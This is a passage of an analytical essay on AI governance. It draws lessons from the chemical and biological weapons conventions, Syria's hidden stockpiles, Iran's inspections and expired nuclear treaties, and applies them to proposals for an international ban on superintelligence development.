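Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other. Chemical and biological weapons don't require any ingredient as scarce as these. A pesticide plant uses much of the same equipment as a nerve agent plant, a vaccine factory can also grow bacteria for a weapon, and textbooks cover much of the science. In these respects, both are more like AI than nuclear weapons are. A separate treaty bans each, and only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

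### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make, store or obtain germs or toxins except for peaceful uses such as medicine, and never to build equipment for spreading them as weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and an inspector who found anthrax there would still have to work out what it was for.

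President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western negotiators doubted that inspectors could find a programme that fitted into a few ordinary buildings, so they settled for a ban without inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work and failed to win enough votes for an investigation.

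#### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

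In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. Researchers settled the question only in the early 1990s, when they interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

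Outsiders learned of the wider programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, before Western experts had seen inside Russia's military laboratories, so no outsider has confirmed that the whole programme closed.

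The Soviet biological weapons programme gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project in time. Tens of thousands of employees kept the programme secret for about fifteen years, partly because many knew only their own part of the work. An insider eventually exposed it, but long after it had produced working weapons.

#### The failed protocol

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the checks it lacked. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created a new organisation to visit them and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. The talks required consensus,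 so they could not continue without American support.

The argument about determined cheats is partly right. If staff can clean a plant's tanks before a visit and say the equipment is for vaccine work, inspectors are unlikely to discover a violation, and a visit that finds nothing is weak evidence of compliance. But supporters of the protocol expected visits only to make cheating slower and riskier, because a state would have to prepare a cover story for each declared site or move the work elsewhere. That would have been a serious burden for a programme as large as the Soviet one, though perhaps not for a small one today.

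In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification on its agenda. Two years later the group failed to reach consensus on creating two new bodies, one for scientific review and one for international cooperation. Neither would have been an inspectorate. In November, Prior (2026) noted in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still had no independent inspection body.

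### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It defines a weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that suit that use. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even if it appears on no list.

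The convention also lists specific chemicals, because inspectors need something more definite to check. Each member declares its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then sends inspectors to compare the declarations with what they find on site. Between April 1997 and June 2014 it carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. Inspectors visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so most declared plants had probably gone seventeen years without a visit. These routine inspections are cooperative and are meant to confirm what a state has declared.

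#### The inspection that nobody requests

The convention provides challenge inspections to look for what a state has not declared, and IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* calls them its most significant provision. Any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment, but must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

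MIRI's draft AI treaty is weaker on this point because its Council must approve a challenge inspection before it can happen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single state can veto a challenge inspection. Even so, no member has ever requested one. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for a challenge inspection.

An accuser has several reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding access to the accuser's own sites. An inspection that finds nothing also helps the accused, even if the accusation is correct. Suppose a government is 70% sure of a violation, and an inspection would find proof of a real violation 40% of the time. The inspection would then have only a 28% chance of finding proof. In the other 72% of cases it would find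 none, although by the formula for clean inspections the probability of a violation would still be 58%.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its coalition partners should have requested a challenge inspection after the April 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of bombing sites they linked to the weapons programme. The article also questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection might have tested that choice before the bombing, but Syria could have used the notice to move its weapons.

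The unused right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, since a state planning a secret factory has to consider that another state might use it, though nobody can measure this effect. An AI authority that counted on such inspections to find hidden computing clusters would be relying on a procedure that governments have avoided for almost thirty years.

### Declared stocks and hidden stocks in Syria

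In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) reported that members had then destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals from eight countries. Inspectors could verify this by checking each item on a list, but that method could not establish that no chemical weapons existed, because the list might be incomplete.

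Syria shows how much the two claims can differ. It joined the convention in 2013 to avert American airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014 to be destroyed, and inspectors verified that all 27 of its declared production facilities had been destroyed. Bashar al-Assad's government nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with breaking the ban on use.

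Inspectors spent years questioning Syria's declaration without finding the missing weapons. A few months after the 2023 milestone, a UN official told the Security Council that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*, the American delegate said Syria's violation was beyond debate, while the Russian delegate said Syria had met all its obligations.

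#### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the period to 23 May, sets out how much was missing:

- Syria had declared 26 locations, but information pointed to more than 100 others that might have been involved.
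- Of 26 problems that inspectors had raised with the declaration since 2014, they had resolved seven.
- They had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025, and at least four of these might be places that Syria should have declared.
- In May they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, at several sites.

If one in five of the remaining places also belonged on the list, inspectors would find about sixteen more. This is only a rough estimate because they don't choose sites at random. Evidence can also disappear while they work. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

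Some of the bombs were the same type the Assad government used in its 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to ABC Color's *ONU ve un avance "trascendental" el hallazgo de armas químicas* (2026). Syria added 42 bombs to its declaration, and inspectors confirmed their destruction in August. Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. It also reported that in early November an OPCW team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons.

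The claim that members had destroyed all declared stockpiles was therefore correct in 2023 but became false when Syria declared the bombs, even though nobody had made a new weapon in between. A change of government had done more to uncover the stockpile than twelve years of questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that late payments by members, particularly the United States, may force the OPCW to cut its work in Syria, which could slow the search.

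There is similar doubt about Russia. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations.

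### Smallpox and horsepox

Smallpox is a harder test of permanence because the effort to eliminate it succeeded. Vaccination campaigns ended natural transmission in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus infects only humans and usually causes a visible rash, so a long period without cases was strong evidence that it was no longer spreading. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official collections, now in Atlanta and Koltsovo, Siberia.

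Even this small list of samples was incomplete. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union also kept producing the virus for weapons after smallpox had been declared eradicated.

Destroying every smallpox sample would not have guaranteed that the virus could never return. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox believed to be extinct in nature, from its published genetic sequence. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, and the team wanted to develop a safer vaccine. Critics objected that the work might help somebody recreate smallpox, whose sequence was also public. A WHO advisory group had already concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning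 could never be eradicated, because the means to recreate the virus would always exist.

Eradication is therefore evidence that the disease is absent today, but not that it can't come back. If a description of a capability survives, anyone with the necessary skill and equipment can use it to rebuild the capability after the last physical example is gone. Controls then have to focus on the rebuilding. Many companies that make DNA to order check customers and sequences for this reason, much as an AI authority would track chips.

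A dangerous AI model would be harder to eliminate than smallpox in one respect. A leftover copy of the model's weights is ready to run, whereas a skilled laboratory must build the virus from its genetic sequence before it can infect anyone. The comparison with horsepox is closer if every copy of the weights is gone and only the published method survives.

### What the bans have achieved

A defender of these treaties can reply that permanence is the wrong standard. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and trained soldiers to use them. No state now openly claims to have such weapons, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Assad hid bombs, but he also gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that he could otherwise have used in the war.

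Stigma probably contributed to this. A government that wants chemical weapons today has to deny having them, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, buy equipment and train troops. Secrecy also raises the cost and lowers the quality of the work. Lost expertise matters too, because weapons makers, like the nuclear designers discussed earlier, rely on skills that documents don't fully record. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to spread anthrax made nobody ill. It did make the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, far fewer than a competent army could have killed.

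It is hard to say how much of the decline the treaties caused. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the convention existed, and armies had practical reasons to dislike weapons that depend on the wind and can harm their own troops. The number of secret programmes is also unknown. The US State Department assesses that Russia and North Korea, both members of the biological convention, have offensive programmes, and no inspectorate exists to confirm or refute this.

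Stigma would also restrain AI less easily. Most governments could renounce nerve gas without giving up anything they valued, but a system that automates research would be very valuable to companies and armies. Disgust at killing with poison is also much older than the treaties, while AI research carries no comparable taboo, though a catastrophe might create one.

The value of a partly effective ban also depends on how much harm the remaining programmes could do. Reducing ten secret programmes to two removes most of the danger if each can do only limited damage, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention remained valuable after Assad broke it. Scher and colleagues would allow no exceptions to a ban on superintelligence, which would achieve much less if it left two programmes running.

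## What happens after a violation is found

An authority that discovers a hidden programme still has to stop it before it succeeds. Suppose discovery comes *D* days after the violator starts, governments take *G* days to agree on a response, and the response takes *A* days to work. If the rebuild time is *R* days, the authority succeeds only if

*D* + *G* + *A* < *R*

The IAEA uses a similar comparison to set its inspection intervals, but better inspections shorten only *D*. The violator can still finish if the council is slow or the response is weak.

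### How long the violator needs

A violator who kept the weights has almost nothing to rebuild. Someone with suitable chips and software could have the model running within hours, though collecting the chips first might take days. A trillion-parameter model fits on 13 H100s, although so few chips limit how much work it can do at once. That might be enough to search a power company's software for flaws. A state that wanted the model to replace thousands of researchers would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

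A violator who kept the code and data but not the weights has to train again, which takes days or months depending on the size of the cluster. Retraining a capability that needed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 100,000 chips almost five months.

Rediscovering the method probably takes years, though nobody has measured this. The time states took to copy a known bomb design is a poor guide, because an AI developer doesn't need to make plutonium and could get help from published research and existing models.

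These rebuild times can be turned into rough odds. Suppose a violation is equally likely to come to light on any day, and on average does so after *m* days. The chance of stopping it in time is then

1 − e<sup>−(*R* − *G* − *A*)/*m*</sup>

if *R* is longer than *G* + *A*, and zero otherwise. The table assumes a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an average of 30 days to discovery, and three years for rediscovering a method.

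| What the violator has | Rebuild time | Chance of stopping it if the response takes 2 days | Chance if the response takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and chips | 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| Method and 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 3% | 0 |
| Method and 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 59% | 39% |
| Method and 100 H100-equivalents | 290 days | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Neither weights nor method | 3 years | Over 99% | Over 99% |

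The last two rows are too optimistic, because small clusters and small research teams are harder to find. If finding a cluster of 100 chips takes 300 days on average, the chance of stopping it falls to about 60%, whether governments respond in two days or fourteen. A fast council helps most against clusters of around a thousand chips. No council could decide quickly enough to stop a violator who already has the weights, so the authority would have to secure the weights beforehand or let somebody act without waiting for a decision.

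Building a new data centre takes months, which may give inspectors an earlier warning. If a state expels inspectors from an existing data centre, the warning is immediate, but a state with a large cluster could then finish training within days.

### From questions to sanctions

The MIRI draft begins with consultation. A government that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused government must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until it opens, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These searches might catch someone carrying model weights on a drive, but they wouldn't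 stop the weights from leaving over a network.

Even if the Council approves the inspection immediately, inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete two runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, though agreeing on a list beforehand would avoid some delay. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but suggest the five days may be too long.

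If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Sanctions generally work too slowly to interrupt a training run. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, and Iran accepted a comprehensive nuclear agreement only in 2015. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions imposed since its first test in 2006. Sanctions might still discourage a state from starting, or wear down a research programme that needs years to succeed.

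Refusing to sell a violator more chips also does little once it has enough. Requiring chips to get regular permission to keep working would be more effective, and the built-in licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose might make this possible. The authority could then withhold permission, but this would work only if the violator had no older chips and couldn't disable the mechanism.

### Sabotage and force under the MIRI draft

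Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member may take them when it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules or is about to. Because the draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the training limits aims at superintelligence, evidence of such a run might be enough to justify an attack.

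Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, harm civilians as little as practical, and stop once the threat has gone. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate.

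The Council can recommend an attack, but a member doesn't need its approval. The Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise the attacker if it finds the attack unjustified. Not requiring approval removes most of the delay for deliberation, since the United States or China could act on its own intelligence within hours. But it also lets the state most afraid of a violation judge whether the evidence is good enough. Governments made that judgement about Iraq in 2003 and were wrong. If the Council needs consensus to rule against an attacker, either founder could block a ruling against itself.

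Scher and colleagues consider these threats essential to their agreement and argue that stating them openly makes them more effective. A promise not to retaliate would probably hold if the United States and China jointly stopped a project in a small country, but it seems much less reliable if one of them bombed the other.

The effect of an attack depends on what the violator still needs. Destroying a large cluster could delay a project that hasn't finished training, especially if a coalition controls the supply of new chips. It would do little against a violator who had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere.

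### Deterrence without a halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to restrain rivals who are still competing in AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that rushes to build superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, other states have reason to disable the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position because such projects are relatively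 easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let one another see more of what happens inside them.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI projects advance gradually, and a training run for a dangerous model can look like one for an ordinary model. An agreed escalation ladder would help only if both sides could recognise each step. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

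MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. This assumption is a form of the timing condition. More openness about data centres would shorten *D* for large projects but would reveal little about a small hidden cluster or a new algorithm.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence through the threat of sabotage as a promising alternative to a race, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding up. But it expects deterrence to delay progress rather than halt it permanently, and warns that sabotage could lead to war. The danger grows if developers protect their projects well against cyberattack, because missile strikes might then be the only credible threat left. Better security also makes a model's weights harder to steal, so a government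 may have to choose between keeping the model safe from criminals and leaving it open to sabotage by rivals.

In reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask which measures would make those threats stabilising. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise treats the proposal as a forecast of what great powers will do.

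If the forecast is right, the dangers of sabotage aren't enough reason to reject the proposal, because they exist with or without it. But the nuclear record gives reason to doubt the forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments may also fail to recognise a decisive project, or decide that a war would be worse. Deterrence might make a rush for superintelligence riskier and slower, but it doesn't guarantee that a rival would act in time.

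### Schelling's argument against abolition

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he argued that "having the bomb" is a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has already made weapons, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

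Abolishing nuclear weapons would leave states able to rebuild them. Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". In a serious one, each former nuclear power would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would hurry to rearm first. The first to succeed might bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or demand that they let in inspectors to find and dismantle those facilities. States would therefore keep rearmament plans on high alert, with targets already chosen.

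*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) distinguishes the worry about rearmament from the argument that nobody can verify disarmament. Schelling also made the latter argument, pointing out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. But a hidden lump of plutonium is still far from a weapon, and a government would need guards, engineers and officials who knew about it, any of whom might talk. The worry about rearmament would remain even if inspectors found every lump, because the knowledge and industry would survive.

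Schelling also raised the more hopeful possibility that rivals might agree to rearm together, up to a small deterrent force, under the inspections they had already set up for disarmament. A 2012 paper from Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation.

#### Does it apply to AI?

The MIRI draft would leave states with even more capacity to rearm than Schelling had in mind, because it lets them keep their chips for permitted uses. A state that diverted a million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. Two such states would have to watch each other constantly, and either might be tempted to attack first in a crisis. Data centres of that size are hard to hide and easy to damage, so threats against them are credible, but they are also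 attractive targets for a surprise attack.

The pressure to be first depends on what a government expects to win. A few nuclear bombs would let a state immediately coerce a rival that had none, whereas a new AI model would first have to be turned into military or economic power. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could give one state complete dominance, in which case being second could be disastrous. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who build it. Two governments that both believed this would have no reason to race, but each would need to trust that the other believed it too and would continue to.

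Schelling favoured keeping nuclear weapons partly because nobody had used them in war for more than sixty years. Frontier AI has no comparable record of stable rivalry, so his argument is stronger as a warning about how a halt might end than as a case against one.

The MIRI draft has no rule for how states could resume development together after a violation. A state that withdraws must remove its chip clusters or make them unusable, even if it is leaving because a rival cheated, and it can still be attacked if it then works towards superintelligence. A government that discovered a rival's secret project might therefore prefer to break the agreement secretly instead of withdrawing. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

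### Iran before and after the strikes

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers was an attempt to meet the timing condition. Negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. They did this by limiting Iran's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and the level of enrichment, which they capped at 3.67%.

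Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which left time for a slow procedure. Iran could delay access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days. The agreement's dispute process could then take 35 days, and the Security Council another 30. These 89 days would leave about nine months of the year if inspectors noticed the violation immediately. The old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no friendly state could protect Iran with a veto. The MIRI draft has no comparable way around its founders' vetoes when the Council decides on sanctions.

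The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In July 2024, the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But even if they had detected a breakout promptly, governments would have had only a few days to agree on a response.

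On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency stopped verification when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and renounced them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

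#### What inspectors can still establish

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which should make it harder to enrich more uranium. They also left inspectors unable to track the uranium Iran already had. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. That fits the agency's warning, reported by Shafaq News, that the unverified material would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

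Satellite images have since shown damaged entrances at the Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and vehicles regularly moving near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images can't show whether the uranium is still inside. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA could give no information about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", or about how many centrifuges Iran has. In 2021, long before the bombing, it had lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

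In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA still can't conclude that Iran has not diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing started. They have been able to inspect the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September, but no other key site. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, stresses that failing to verify the material doesn't prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons.

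Some evidence suggests that Iran did not rush to rebuild. In October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). In June he had described a widespread impression that the uranium was still near Isfahan. Neither statement rules out work at a site that nobody outside Iran has found.

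#### Why the inspectors have not returned

Iran refuses to discuss a return to normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iranian officials also accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, since both rounds of bombing followed IAEA findings. Their suspicion grew in November, when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Such rewards may attract informants, which is their purpose in plans for monitoring AI, but they can also lead a government to treat inspectors as spies.

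The Security Council has been unable to break the deadlock since the IAEA's board referred Iran to it in September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda. They lost eleven to two because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, but either could veto new sanctions.

An attack on an AI project could leave governments in a similar position. Bombs would destroy chips, as they destroyed centrifuges, and slow further training. But any weights the violator had already moved would be as hard to account for as the uranium and, unlike the uranium, would be ready to use. If the violator then expelled the inspectors, the authority would know less about the project than it did before the attack.

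## Whether any institution can keep a ban for ever

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years. To keep a promise that a dangerous capability will never return, an authority would have to avoid failure every year indefinitely, and even a very small yearly risk of failure adds up to a large one over enough years.

Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that the ban fails in year *t*, given that it has lasted until then. Failure means that somebody builds the forbidden capability, whether in a secret project, after leaving the agreement, or because the authority has stopped enforcing its rules. The chance that the ban survives *T* years is

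(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>T</sub>*)

| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the year | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth of itself each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A constant risk, however small, makes failure certain in the end. A falling risk can do the same. In the third row, the risk drops from 10% in the first year to 0.1% in the hundredth and keeps falling, but the ban still fails eventually because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Since 1 − *p* is never larger than e<sup>−*p*</sup>, the chance of survival can't exceed e raised to minus that sum, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows. The ban has some chance of lasting for ever only if failure is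 not certain in any year and the yearly risks add up to a finite number, such as the 0.2 in the last row.

Even 82% is not a guarantee. A strict guarantee would need a risk of exactly zero in every year.

The risk that an AI ban will be broken may instead rise, because better methods keep reducing the computation a violator needs. These reductions can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such discovery could come with little warning.

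The authority also could not use its own record to show that the risk of failure was low. A ban that fails at a constant rate of 3/*n* a year has about a 5% chance of lasting *n* years, so *n* years without a failure would rule out only rates above 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. It would therefore take about 3,000 years without a failure to show that the risk was below 0.1% a year, and a new technology could still change that risk the year after.

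### How long arms treaties last

Most arms treaties let members leave. A member of the NPT may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. When North Korea revived it in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

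The United States has left two treaties that were meant to last indefinitely. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2002 to build them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the limits.

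New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had already used a five-year extension. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and argued for a new treaty that included China.

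Both sides halted the treaty's inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped the required data exchanges, though both governments said they still observed the numerical limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. So for its last three years the treaty was legally in force, but neither side could check the other in the agreed way.

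Nothing has replaced it. The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. In October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the two sides were not holding talks on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), which added that Russia had received no reply to its proposals.

Trump, Xi and Putin promised dialogue to reduce nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports no concrete agreement on arms control. China wants the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. It has more than 600 warheads and they each have more than 5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said at the meeting. The Russian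 news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported that Ryabkov said the next day there were still no grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control.

The ABM, INF and New START treaties were in force for a combined 76 years, and all three have ended. At that rate, about 4% a year, a ban would have less than a 2% chance of lasting a century. The figure is too pessimistic as a general estimate because it counts only treaties that ended, one of them on schedule. The NPT has lasted 56 years with a single withdrawal, and no state has left the biological or chemical weapons conventions. But a treaty can also last while members secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did for years under the biological convention, and such violations would count as failures of a guarantee about AI.

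#### Making it harder to leave

The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw on the same grounds as the NPT, though it must first surrender its chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective and suggest three stronger ones:

- the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either permanently shut down the other's;
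- new chips could need continuing approval from several governments, which would withhold it from a state that left;
- important data centres could stand in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

These measures would make an open withdrawal less useful, but each would give governments a new weapon. A government that could switch off a rival's data centres might threaten to do so in a trade dispute, or do it at the start of a war. The measures also wouldn't work on chips that a state had secretly made without the switches or locks. And the founders would have to accept the measures voluntarily, which they are least likely to do if they think they may one day want to leave.

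### A world with one decision-maker

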